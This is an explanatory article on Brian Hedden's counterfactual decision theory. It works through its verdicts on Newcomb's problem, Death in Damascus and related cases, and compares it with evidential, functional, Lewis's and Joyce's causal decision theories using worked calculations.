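# Brian Hedden's counterfactual decision theory and its verdicts on Newcomb-like problems

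## What the theory says: judging an action by what would happen if you performed it

According to counterfactual decision theory, a theory of rational choice, you should judge each action open to you by what would likely happen if you performed it. Brian Hedden defended the theory in a 2022 talk at the London School of Economics and a 2023 article in *Mind*, both titled *Counterfactual Decision Theory*. Philosophers had usually treated it as one way of stating causal decision theory, an older and better-known view. Hedden holds that it is a separate and better theory. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) replies that Hedden has described causal decision theory itself.

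Both theories start from expected value. To find the expected value of an action, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The probabilities have to depend on the action. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. She wrongly treats the result as settled, when studying would make passing more likely. Decision theorists agree that this is a mistake, but they disagree about what kind of dependence between action and outcome the probabilities should reflect. Newcomb's problem divides them most sharply.

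### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. You face a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that you would one-box, and left the box empty if it guessed that you would two-box. You know all of this, and you want as much money as you can get.

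| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome O by its probability conditional on the action A, written P(O | A), which is the probability that A and O are both true divided by the probability of A. Since the predictor is reliable, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there and two-boxing that it is not, so EDT favours one-boxing. Its defenders can point out that most people who took one box left with a million, while most who took both left with a thousand.

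Under causal decision theory (CDT), a family of theories, you judge an action by what causally depends on it and hold fixed everything you can't influence. The predictor either filled the opaque box or left it empty before you chose, and you can't change its contents now. In either column of the table, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so CDT favours two-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents two common arguments for two-boxing. The first imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. Whatever the friend saw, they would advise you to take both boxes, so you know their advice without hearing it. The second argument addresses the fact that one-boxers tend to end up richer. Business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class would not make you rich. One-boxers did well because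 the predictor had offered them a better pair of options. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without settling it.

### Two readings of "if you had one-boxed"

Hedden's theory rests on statements about what would happen if you acted in a certain way. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, called such statements counterfactuals and gave them the notation decision theorists still use, A □→ B, which means "if A were the case, B would be the case". A may turn out to be true, as when you ask what would happen if you took the train tomorrow and then take it.

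Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that the counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the nearest possible world where A holds, meaning the one most like the actual world. Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on which similarities matter. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, illustrates this with a conversation on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. One speaker says that if you were to jump, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you were to jump, there would be a net and you would live. Neither remark sounds false. The first speaker holds fixed that there is no net, while you hold fixed your wish to live and let the net vary.

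Newcomb's problem produces the same ambiguity. Imagine that the predictor never errs, and that you took both boxes and walked away with $1,000. Gallow observes that many people can hear each of these sentences as true:

- "If you had one-boxed, you would have been predicted to one-box", and so you would have had the million.
- "If you had one-boxed, you would (still) have been predicted to two-box", and so you would have had nothing.

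The sentence in which you get the million has a *backtracking reading*. On this reading, we suppose that you chose differently and infer the different past that choice would have required. For the sentence in which you get nothing, we keep the past as it was and change only your choice and whatever it influences.

Hedden calls the counterfactuals that matter to the theory "standard counterfactuals". Gallow takes these to be non-backtracking counterfactuals, on which the prediction would be the same whatever you chose, and calls them "causal counterfactuals" because they show which parts of the world are under your control. Hedden resists that name, and much of the later dispute grows out of this disagreement over terminology. Hedden grants that causation and standard counterfactuals are related, but notes that even David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, denied that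 "A causes B" simply means "if A were the case, B would be the case".

### The formula

Hedden's preferred version of the theory assigns each available action A a number:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

O is a possible outcome, described fully enough to cover what you care about, and Σ means you add up the terms for all the possible outcomes. V(O) is how much you value O. P is your probability function, which measures how confident you are in each proposition, so P(A □→ O) is your confidence that O would result if you did A. You should choose an action whose U is at least as high as that of any alternative.

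The formula is much older than Hedden's article. Stalnaker suggested it in a 1972 letter to Lewis, as a way to make maximising expected value agree with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. They distinguished two quantities that an agent might maximise. The first measures how welcome the news of an action would be, and is calculated with conditional probabilities, as in EDT. The second measures how well the action would serve the agent's ends, and is calculated with the probabilities of counterfactuals. Stalnaker wrote the formula in terms of states of the world, such as what the predictor guessed, while the version above uses outcomes. Gallow notes that the two versions are equivalent if an outcome is just an action combined with a state.

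The student's decision shows the formula at work. Take the figures from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*: passing after studying is worth 1 to her, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5 and failing without studying −2. Suppose she is 90% confident that she would pass if she studied, and 20% confident that she would pass if she did not. Then:

- U(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
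- U(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study, even though not studying is worth more to her if she passes and worth more if she fails.

EDT gives the same answer here, because her studying is evidence of a pass only through its effect on her chances. The two theories give different answers when an action is evidence of something it doesn't cause. The textbook's example is a story tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Suppose you believe it. Smoking is worth 1 to you without cancer and −9 with it, while abstaining is worth 0 without cancer and −10 with it. Your probability of cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. EDT assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, so it favours abstaining.

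Now apply the counterfactual formula, on the non-backtracking reading. You believe that smoking would make no difference to whether you get cancer. Your confidence that you would get cancer if you smoked is therefore the same as your confidence that you would get it if you abstained, and both equal your overall probability of cancer. If you think you are as likely to smoke as not, that probability is 0.5. Smoking comes out at −4 and abstaining at −5. (Some defenders of EDT reply that you would already feel the desire the gene produces. Once you have taken the desire into account, lighting up is no further evidence of the gene, and EDT favours smoking too.)

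The probability of a counterfactual and the corresponding conditional probability are nonetheless closely related. If you do perform A, then "if you performed A, O would result" is true exactly when O results. So once you become certain that you will perform A, your confidence in A □→ O must equal your probability for O given A. Melissa Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sees this as a problem for the whole debate between EDT and its counterfactual rival. In the smoking case, though, this equality doesn't change the ranking. If you become certain that you will smoke, your probability of cancer rises to 0.8. The counterfactual formula now puts smoking at −7, just as EDT does, but it puts abstaining at −8, because abstaining would not remove the gene. The theories still disagree about the value of the action you are not going to take, and choosing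 involves comparing your action with such alternatives. However, the counterfactual values changed as you became surer of what you would do, and in some decisions a change of that sort is enough to reverse the ranking.

### Counterfactual determinacy

The student's probabilities that she would pass if she studied and that she would fail if she studied add up to one. This requires exactly one of the two counterfactuals to be true, whether or not she knows which. The general assumption, called *counterfactual determinacy*, is that each available action has one definite outcome that would result from it.

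A coin that nobody has tossed is a hard case for the assumption. On Stalnaker's account, there is a single nearest world in which someone tosses it, and in that world it lands either heads or tails. Lewis changed the account so that a counterfactual is true only if its second half holds in all the sufficiently near worlds where its first half holds. If the coin lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others, then "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false.

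Gallow uses a bet to show what this does to the formula. You can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Taking the bet leaves you $99 or $100 poorer, and declining costs nothing. Given counterfactual determinacy and a fair coin, you would be 50% confident in each result:

U(bet) = 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5

Now suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land, so that "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. If you are certain of this, you give each of them probability zero:

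U(bet) = 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0

Declining also has a value of 0, so the formula ranks the two options equally and permits you to choose the one that loses you at least $99. You would certainly lose money, but there is no particular amount that you would lose, so the loss drops out of the sum and the weights no longer add up to one.

A weaker assumption will not solve this problem. Some philosophers accept that "either you would win if you took the bet, or you would lose if you took it" is true but deny that either half is true by itself. The formula needs a probability for each half, and on that view each half still gets zero. Hedden is attracted to counterfactual determinacy and therefore prefers the simple formula, but also proposes alternatives that don't assume determinacy, similar to Lewis's theory and James Joyce's.

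### Hedden's thesis

Hedden's claim to have a rival to CDT rests on the idea that what an action would cause can differ from what would happen if you performed it, and that when they differ, rational choice should follow the latter. It cannot rest on the formula, which Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed as a solution to Newcomb's problem and which philosophers have long counted as CDT. Hedden offers three kinds of case in support. In cases of overdetermination, an action causes a good outcome that would have happened anyway. In cases of constitution, performing the action is itself the good outcome. In cases of determinism, the laws of nature or the past would have been different if you had acted differently, although your action cannot cause them to be different.

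## What the theory recommends in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Hedden's formula gives opposite answers to Newcomb's problem on the two readings of "if you had one-boxed". On the non-backtracking reading, the opaque box would hold the same amount whatever you did. Let q be your probability that it holds the million. Then q is also your confidence that you would get $1,000,000 if you one-boxed, and your confidence that you would get $1,001,000 if you two-boxed. If every dollar matters equally to you:

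- U(one-box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q
- U(two-box) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If you are sure you will one-box, q is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $991,000. If you are sure you will two-box, q is 0.01, and the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Becoming surer that you will two-box lowers both values by the same amount.

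On the backtracking reading, the prediction would have been different if you had chosen differently. With the same predictor, you are 99% confident that you would find the million if you one-boxed, and only 1% confident that you would find it if you two-boxed:

- U(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- U(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT assigns the same values. One-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor's reliability is above 50.05%.

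The verdict therefore depends on how you read the counterfactual. Hedden's own summary of the theory fits either reading, but there are two reasons to think the theory recommends two-boxing. Gibbard and Harper, who published the same formula, argued that it does, as Dorst reports in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. And if Gallow is right that Hedden's "standard counterfactuals" are non-backtracking, the theory implies two-boxing. Hedden does hold that, under deterministic laws, either the laws or the past would have been different if you had acted differently. But philosophers who let the past vary in this way usually limit the differences to microscopic details, so the boxes would still contain the same money.

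The non-backtracking reading may not be the standard one. *Two-boxing is irrational* considers two claims you could make before choosing: that if you were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and that if you were to two-box, the predictor would have foreseen that. On the non-backtracking reading, the claim about the option you won't take is false, even if the predictor never errs. The article expresses doubt that ordinary English works this way. Causal decision theorists have an easy answer. Brian Skyrms, one of the founders of CDT, stipulated that the counterfactuals in his theory hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence. Hedden can't give that answer so easily, because it makes causal influence determine which counterfactuals matter.

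### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the two values rise and fall together as you change your mind about what you will do. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory, they move in opposite directions. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, retells the old story behind the problem. Death tells a man in the market at Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

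To turn the story into a decision problem, suppose that Death predicted yesterday which city you would be in and must now keep to that prediction. If you are in the same city as Death tomorrow, you die. Otherwise you survive. Say that Death's predictions are right 90% of the time, that surviving is worth 10 to you and dying 0, and that p is your probability of going to Aleppo. Death will be in Aleppo if he correctly predicted a trip there or wrongly predicted one, so your probability that he will be there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. Your probability that he will be in Damascus is 0.9 − 0.8p. On the non-backtracking reading, your choice makes no difference to where he is, so:

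- U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p
- U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

| Your probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

If you are fairly sure that you will stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks much safer. Once you have nearly decided on Aleppo, you expect Death to be there, and Damascus looks safer by the same margin. CDT has the same instability, because it too holds Death's location fixed while comparing the cities. Framing the theory in terms of what would happen, rather than what you would cause, does not remove the instability. The backtracking reading would remove it, since each city is then always worth 1 because Death would probably have foreseen either choice, but that reading also favours one-boxing.

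Hedden had worked on cases like this before, in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015). Hare and Hedden examine theories that imply what they call decision dependence: in some cases, how you ought to act depends partly on your beliefs about how you will act. They mean the "ought" that depends on your beliefs rather than on the facts. If you are hungry at a party and have no idea that the hors d'oeuvres carry botulism, you ought in this sense to eat them. The table shows that the counterfactual formula implies decision dependence too.

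Death in Damascus is self-frustrating, since leaning towards a city counts against going there. The decision becomes self-reinforcing if, instead of Death, a benefactor who predicts equally well has left a present worth 10 in the city where she expected you to be. Aleppo is then worth 1 + 8p and Damascus 9 − 8p, so the formula favors whichever trip you already expect to make.

### Deliberating until your probabilities settle

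In 2012 James Joyce proposed that in an unstable case you should deliberate until your probabilities stop changing, rather than act on the values you start with. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work through an example in which Death's predictions are always right, your life is worth $1,000 to you, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If you begin 90% sure that you will stay, staying has an expected value of $100 and fleeing $899.

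You believe that you act on such calculations, so this one should make you more confident that you will flee. That makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive. You recalculate and adjust your confidence until another calculation would give you no new evidence. If you adjust gradually enough, you stop when your probability of staying is 0.5005, where the options are equally good. In the version with the table, you stop at p = 0.5.

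How quickly you adjust can affect where you end up. In an example from Schwarz's chapter, you may take one of three boxes. The transparent box always contains £100, and a demon has filled the red and green boxes according to her prediction.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

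If the three predictions seem equally likely, red is best. If you then become certain that you will take red, green looks better, and if you become certain of green, the transparent box looks better still. Once you are certain of the transparent box, all three are worth £100, so you have no reason to change. If you instead adjust your confidence in small steps, you end up two-thirds confident of red and one-third confident of green. Each of them is then worth £110, and you have no reason to consider the transparent box. So Joyce's advice to keep adjusting until you settle also needs a rule for how to adjust.

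It also leaves open what you should do once you have settled. Joyce thinks you may then choose either city or toss a coin with any bias. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar theory of deliberation, thinks CDT determines only what you should believe about your choice, not which choice is rational.

Arif Ahmed devised a case that challenges both views. Death always correctly predicts where you will go if you decide for yourself, and travel is free. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin and use it to pick the city. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin, but not how it will land. Soares and Levinstein calculate that buying it is worth $499, a 50% chance of saving a life worth $1,000, minus the $1 price. However likely you think Death is to be in each city, going to at least one of them is worth $500 or more. According to CDT, you should therefore keep your dollar, even though you are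 certain to die without the coin and have a 50% chance of surviving with it. Hedden's formula gives the same numbers on the non-backtracking reading, so it faces the same objection. You know in advance that you will go to the wrong city without the coin, which weakens the reply that the other city would have saved you for free.

### Murder Lesion and the obvious repair

The trouble in Death in Damascus arises because choosing an action gives you evidence about what it would lead to. An obvious repair is to include that evidence when you evaluate an action A, by replacing P(A □→ O) in the formula with P(A □→ O | A), the probability of the counterfactual *given that you perform A*.

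Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case (2007) makes the repair attractive. You are deciding whether to shoot a dictator. Life in your country will improve if you hit him, but he will make it much worse if you miss. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and makes them miss. Egan thinks you shouldn't shoot, because finding yourself shooting would give you good reason to think you had the lesion.

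Soares and Levinstein give figures for a version that Joyce discussed. The lesion affects 20% of people. Of those who have it, 80% shoot and all of them miss. Of those who don't have it, 10% shoot and all of them hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing −30 and holding fire 0. If you start with a 20% probability that you have the lesion, the counterfactual formula gives:

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

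That is better than holding fire. But 16% of the population have the lesion and shoot, while 8% shoot without having it, so two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. The repaired formula uses that proportion:

U(shoot) = ⅔ × (−30) + ⅓ × 10 ≈ −16.7

You should hold fire, as Egan thinks. Joyce's method gives a less definite answer. You deliberate until your probability of having the lesion reaches 25%, at which point shooting and holding fire are both worth 0. On these figures, you would then be about 32% confident that you will shoot. Soares and Levinstein find this unsatisfactory. They imagine a case in which almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost nobody else does. An agent who decides by flipping a coin weighted to match her probabilities then shoots a quarter of the time and averages −7.5, while one who never shoots gets 0.

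The repair gives an attractive verdict and has a plausible rationale. You normally expect your later opinions to be better informed than your present ones. So if you know how your views about the effects of shooting would change once you had shot, it seems reasonable to use those later views now.

However, Fusco uses a result from Gibbard and Harper to show that the repair turns the theory into EDT. The proof assumes two principles about counterfactuals. By *modus ponens*, if A and A □→ O are both true, then O is true. By *conditional excluded middle*, either A □→ O or A □→ not-O is true. The proof runs as follows.

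1. Suppose that you do perform A. If A □→ O is true, O is true by modus ponens.
2. Now suppose that you perform A and O is true. Then A □→ not-O must be false, since otherwise modus ponens would make O false. By conditional excluded middle, A □→ O is true.
3. So whenever A is true, O and A □→ O are either both true or both false.
4. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A □→ O | A) = P((A □→ O) and A) / P(A).
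5. By step 3, "(A □→ O) and A" is true in exactly the cases where "O and A" is true. So the right-hand side equals P(O and A) / P(A), which is P(O | A).

The repaired weights are therefore the same as EDT's in every decision. In Newcomb's problem, they make one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the repair doesn't produce a theory that recommends two-boxing but not shooting. The repaired theory also shares EDT's odd recommendations about information. In an exercise in Schwarz's chapter, the demon threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay £100,000. EDT recommends paying, because once you had seen the contents you would take both boxes whatever they were, and the demon would probably have foreseen that and left the box empty.

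Giving up conditional excluded middle doesn't avoid the result. You could then say that there is no fact about whether a coin would land heads, only about what its chance of heads would be, but Fusco shows that a version of the proof still works for counterfactuals about chances. She favours a more radical response, denying that you learn such counterfactuals the way you learn ordinary facts. Accepting one would constrain your probabilities directly, much as accepting "it might rain" requires you to give rain a probability above zero. The proof would then no longer describe how your opinions should change when you act.

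Joyce's method compares all the options using a single set of probabilities, so it doesn't turn into EDT. The repair instead evaluates each option, such as shooting or holding fire, with the opinions you would have if you chose it. In Newcomb's problem, it therefore compares one-boxing when you expect the opaque box to contain $1,000,000 with two-boxing when you expect it to be empty. Under Joyce's method, two-boxing is $1,000 ahead at every step of deliberation.

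### Programs and copies

Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem is a deterministic computer program, and that the predictor made its prediction yesterday by running an exact copy on the same input, so the copy's choice matches the one the program makes today. On the non-backtracking reading, Hedden's formula still favours two-boxing. The copy has already run and the opaque box is already full or empty, so the box would contain the same amount whichever option the program took.

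Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a theory designed for such cases. According to functional decision theory (FDT), you should treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. In the same way, if the program's function had a different output, the copy would act differently too. Under FDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

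Yudkowsky and Soares write expected value in a form that looks just like Hedden's, multiplying each outcome's value by the probability that the outcome would occur in the hypothetical scenario where you perform the action. They argue that EDT, CDT and FDT all fit this form but construct the scenario differently. FDT does not simply adopt the backtracking reading. If a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, you could backtrack from smoking to the lesion and decide to abstain. FDT lets a prediction vary with your decision because the predictor has modelled your reasoning. A lesion doesn't model your reasoning, so FDT holds it fixed and favours smoking.

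FDT and Hedden's formula differ most starkly in a case that Soares and Levinstein call Death on Olympus. Death is a perfect predictor, and you can be in Damascus, in Aleppo or on Mount Olympus when he comes. Dying in either city is worth 0. Dying on Olympus is worth 500, because you get to talk to the gods. Escaping Death is worth 1,000 in a city but −1 on Olympus, once you account for the climb. Wherever Death is, either city would be better than Olympus, so Hedden's formula, on its non-backtracking reading, rules out the climb. FDT recommends the climb, since Death would be wherever you decided to go.

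Hedden's theory disagrees with FDT about copies, although one online commenter has suggested that it looks like a version of FDT. The commenter observes that causation seems to run in only one direction, whereas counterfactuals can run in both. It can be true that if you chose A, your simulation would choose A, and also that if your simulation chose A, you would. This is a good reason to distinguish counterfactuals from causation, but it doesn't make the two theories alike. If the simulation ran yesterday and chose something else, "if you chose A, your simulation would have chosen A" is false on the non-backtracking reading. Hedden's formula would need a different reading to agree with FDT here, and an ordinary backtracking reading might also change its verdict about the lesion.

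The theories also begin from different suppositions, Hedden's that you perform a certain action and FDT's that a certain function has a certain output. If the function actually has another output, FDT's supposition is logically impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*, and on Lewis's account every counterpossible is trivially true. Applied to FDT's suppositions, Hedden's formula would then give every outcome of the option not taken a probability of one, and the resulting sum would be useless.

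The designer of a program that follows FDT would therefore have to specify how it should reason about its own possible outputs. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* explores two methods, one using graphical models and the other proof search. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. The designer would also need a way to decide which other systems count as running the same function, including predictors that only approximate it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT may be underdefined in places, and proposes building well-defined variants that achieve what it was meant to achieve.

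FDT's recommendation in Murder Lesion can depend on how the lesion works. A lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, so Soares and Levinstein have to say how it could affect what an FDT agent does. In their version, the lesion makes the agent more likely to have wiring that sometimes makes them shoot automatically, whatever FDT recommends. When FDT is in control, the decision to shoot is no longer evidence of the lesion. The probability of having the lesion is then 20%, shooting is worth 2 on average, and FDT recommends shooting.

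## How the theory differs from Lewis's and Joyce's causal decision theories

Hedden uses the same formula as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, so any disagreement with causal decision theory must be with its later versions. Two of the best known are David Lewis's (1981) and James Joyce's (1999). Their formulas look quite different from Hedden's, but in many decisions all three give each action the same value.

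### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

In Lewis's theory, you start by listing the ways your choice might matter. A *dependency hypothesis*, K, is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. You work out how good an action would be if each hypothesis were true, and weight the results by how likely you think each hypothesis is:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(AK)

V(AK) is the value you expect given that you do A and K is true. The weight P(K) is the same for every action. If you replaced it with P(K | A), the formula would be EDT's.

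The student deciding whether to study was 90% confident that she would pass if she studied and 20% confident that she would pass if she didn't. Suppose she is also sure that studying wouldn't make her fail. Her opinions then divide into three dependency hypotheses:

| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
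| She would pass only if she studied | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She would fail either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Lewis's formula gives studying a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, the same values as Hedden's formula. Her 90% confidence that she would pass if she studied is the sum of 0.2 and 0.7. Hedden's formula adds these probabilities before multiplying by the value of the outcome, while Lewis's multiplies first and then adds.

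Each hypothesis in the table is a pair of counterfactuals. Lewis rejected counterfactual determinacy, so his hypotheses usually specify what the *chances* would be if you did each action, not what the outcome would be. This solves the problem with the bet in which you pay $100 to win $1 on a coin toss. You are certain of a single hypothesis, that the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads if you took the bet, so taking it is worth −99.5, and the sum now includes the loss.

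### Joyce's imaging

Joyce's formula adds up the values of possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things could be:

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) · V(W)

Pᴬ stands for your probabilities on the supposition that you do A. Joyce obtains them by *imaging*, which moves each world's probability to the worlds that might obtain if you did A in that world.

The smoking case shows how this differs from EDT's conditional probabilities. In this case, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, smoking itself is harmless, and you think you are as likely to smoke as not.

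| World | Your probability | Conditional on smoking | Imaged on smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| You smoke and get cancer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| You smoke and stay healthy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| You abstain and get cancer | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| You abstain and stay healthy | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

To get the probabilities conditional on smoking, you discard the worlds where you abstain and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each world where you abstain to the world that would have been actual if you had smoked. If you abstain and get cancer, you have the gene, and you would still have had it if you had smoked, so that world's probability of 0.1 moves to the world where you smoke and get cancer. By the same reasoning, the 0.4 for abstaining and staying healthy moves to smoking and staying healthy. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, the same as under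 Hedden's formula.

When the result would be a matter of chance, you divide a world's probability among several others. If you decline the coin bet in a world, you move half of that world's probability to worlds where you take the bet and win, and half to worlds where you take it and lose. Jordan Howard Sobel had developed a theory of this kind before Joyce, and both interpreted it in terms of counterfactuals. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Joyce writes that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done", which is very close to Hedden's summary of counterfactual decision theory.

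### When the three formulas agree

Gallow proves that Lewis's formula and Hedden's give every action the same value when the following conditions hold:

- Counterfactual determinacy is true.
- Each outcome settles everything you care about.
- Each outcome consists of one of your available actions together with a state of the world, such as "you take both boxes and the opaque one is empty".
- "If you did A, S would be certain to happen" amounts to the same thing as "if you did A, S would happen".
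- Each dependency hypothesis is a list of counterfactuals specifying the outcome of every available action.

Joyce's formula agrees with Hedden's under the first four conditions if, in imaging on A, the share of a world w's probability that moves to another world v equals the chance v would have had if you had done A in w.

Lewis's and Joyce's formulas can agree even without counterfactual determinacy if three conditions hold. There must be a definite fact about what the chances would be if you did each action. Imaging and the dependency hypotheses must both follow those chances. Your own probabilities, conditional on an action and a dependency hypothesis, must also match those chances, which they might not if, for example, a reliable message from the future had told you how a coin would land.

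### When even the chances are indefinite

Joyce doubted that there is always a fact about the chances. His example is the chance that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would grow up to be a dentist. He says there is no fact about what that chance is, because nothing in the actual world makes one figure right and the others wrong.

If so, Lewis's theory has the same problem that the coin bet raised for Hedden's formula. Every statement of the form "if you had another child, her chance of becoming a dentist would be x" is false. No dependency hypothesis of Lewis's kind is then true, and the weights no longer add up to one. Lewis accepted the assumption of definite chances "not without misgivings". He wrote that his approach and Sobel's would diverge if it failed, but he put off dealing with that case. Joyce thought that the assumption does fail and that decision theorists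 should side with Sobel.

Joyce's theory requires only that the imaged probability of an outcome lie between two limits. The lower limit is the chance you expect the outcome would have, counting cases with no definite chance as zero. The upper limit is one minus the lower limit for the outcome's not happening, calculated in the same way. Suppose you are 50% confident that the extra child would have a 2% chance of becoming a dentist, and 50% confident that she would have no definite chance. Joyce's theory then permits any figure from 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.51. If you are certain that there is no definite chance, it permits anything from 0 to 1. The formula still applies, but you need another way to choose the number. Gallow suggests using your own probabilities, given everything that would definitely be true if you acted.

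Hedden makes two proposals for readers who reject counterfactual determinacy. The first keeps Lewis's formula but redefines the dependency hypotheses as "maximally specific ways that things might be in ways counterfactually independent of your ...", so that each hypothesis includes everything that would be true whatever you did. The second uses imaging and adds up the values of outcomes instead of worlds. Gallow shows that the second proposal always gives the same result as Joyce's formula if the outcomes settle everything you care about.

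The hypotheses in the first proposal may be more detailed than Lewis's. A hypothesis about the student's exam might also specify tomorrow's weather on Mars. Gallow proves that such extra detail doesn't change any action's value, as long as there are definite chances and your probabilities follow them. But Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts that there are definite outcomes should also doubt that there are always definite chances. This is a disagreement with Lewis about what to do if counterfactual determinacy fails, though Hedden is inclined to think it holds. Joyce, who defends CDT, had raised the same doubt.

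### Breaking a window that is about to break

If the formulas agree this often, Hedden needs some other reason to prefer counterfactual decision theory. The first argument concerns *overdetermination*, in which an action causes something that would have happened without it. You want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window itself, but throwing takes effort. Say that the broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort costs 1. The window would break whatever you did, so the counterfactual formula gives:

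- U(throw) = 10 − 1 = 9
- U(don't throw) = 10

You shouldn't throw. But if you counted only what each action would cause, you would conclude that you should. Throwing would cause the window to break and take some effort, so it would be worth 9. Not throwing would cause nothing, so it would be worth 0.

Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, considers replacing the probability that an outcome *would obtain* with the probability that your action would *cause* it. In one of his cases, Suzy, who has been throwing badly, wants a bottle broken. Billy, who hardly ever misses, will throw only if she doesn't. Say that she has a 10% chance of hitting the bottle, he has a 90% chance, and breaking it is worth 10. The counterfactual formula gives throwing a value of 1 and holding back a value of 9. If holding back doesn't count as a cause, the causal formula gives throwing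 a value of 1 and holding back a value of 0. Under the causal formula, Suzy should then throw, even though this cuts the probability that the bottle breaks from 90% to 10%.

The causal formula's verdicts also depend on whether *not* doing something can be a cause. If keeping your rock in your hand would cause the window to break by letting the other rock through, the causal formula would assign not throwing a value of 10, and you shouldn't throw after all. It would be odd to have to settle whether omissions can be causes before deciding whether to throw a rock at a window that is going to break anyway.

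No established version of CDT uses the causal formula. Hedden grants that every existing version recommends not throwing, but objects that this recommendation abandons CDT's guiding thought, which is to "evaluate actions in terms of how likely they are to cause good results". The complaint has some basis in what causal decision theorists have written. Lewis opens his 1981 article by remarking that the usual theory avoids the thought that the best action is the one the agent believes "will most tend to cause good results". More recently, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* describes causal decision theorists as united in thinking that rational agents "act to causally promote the good".

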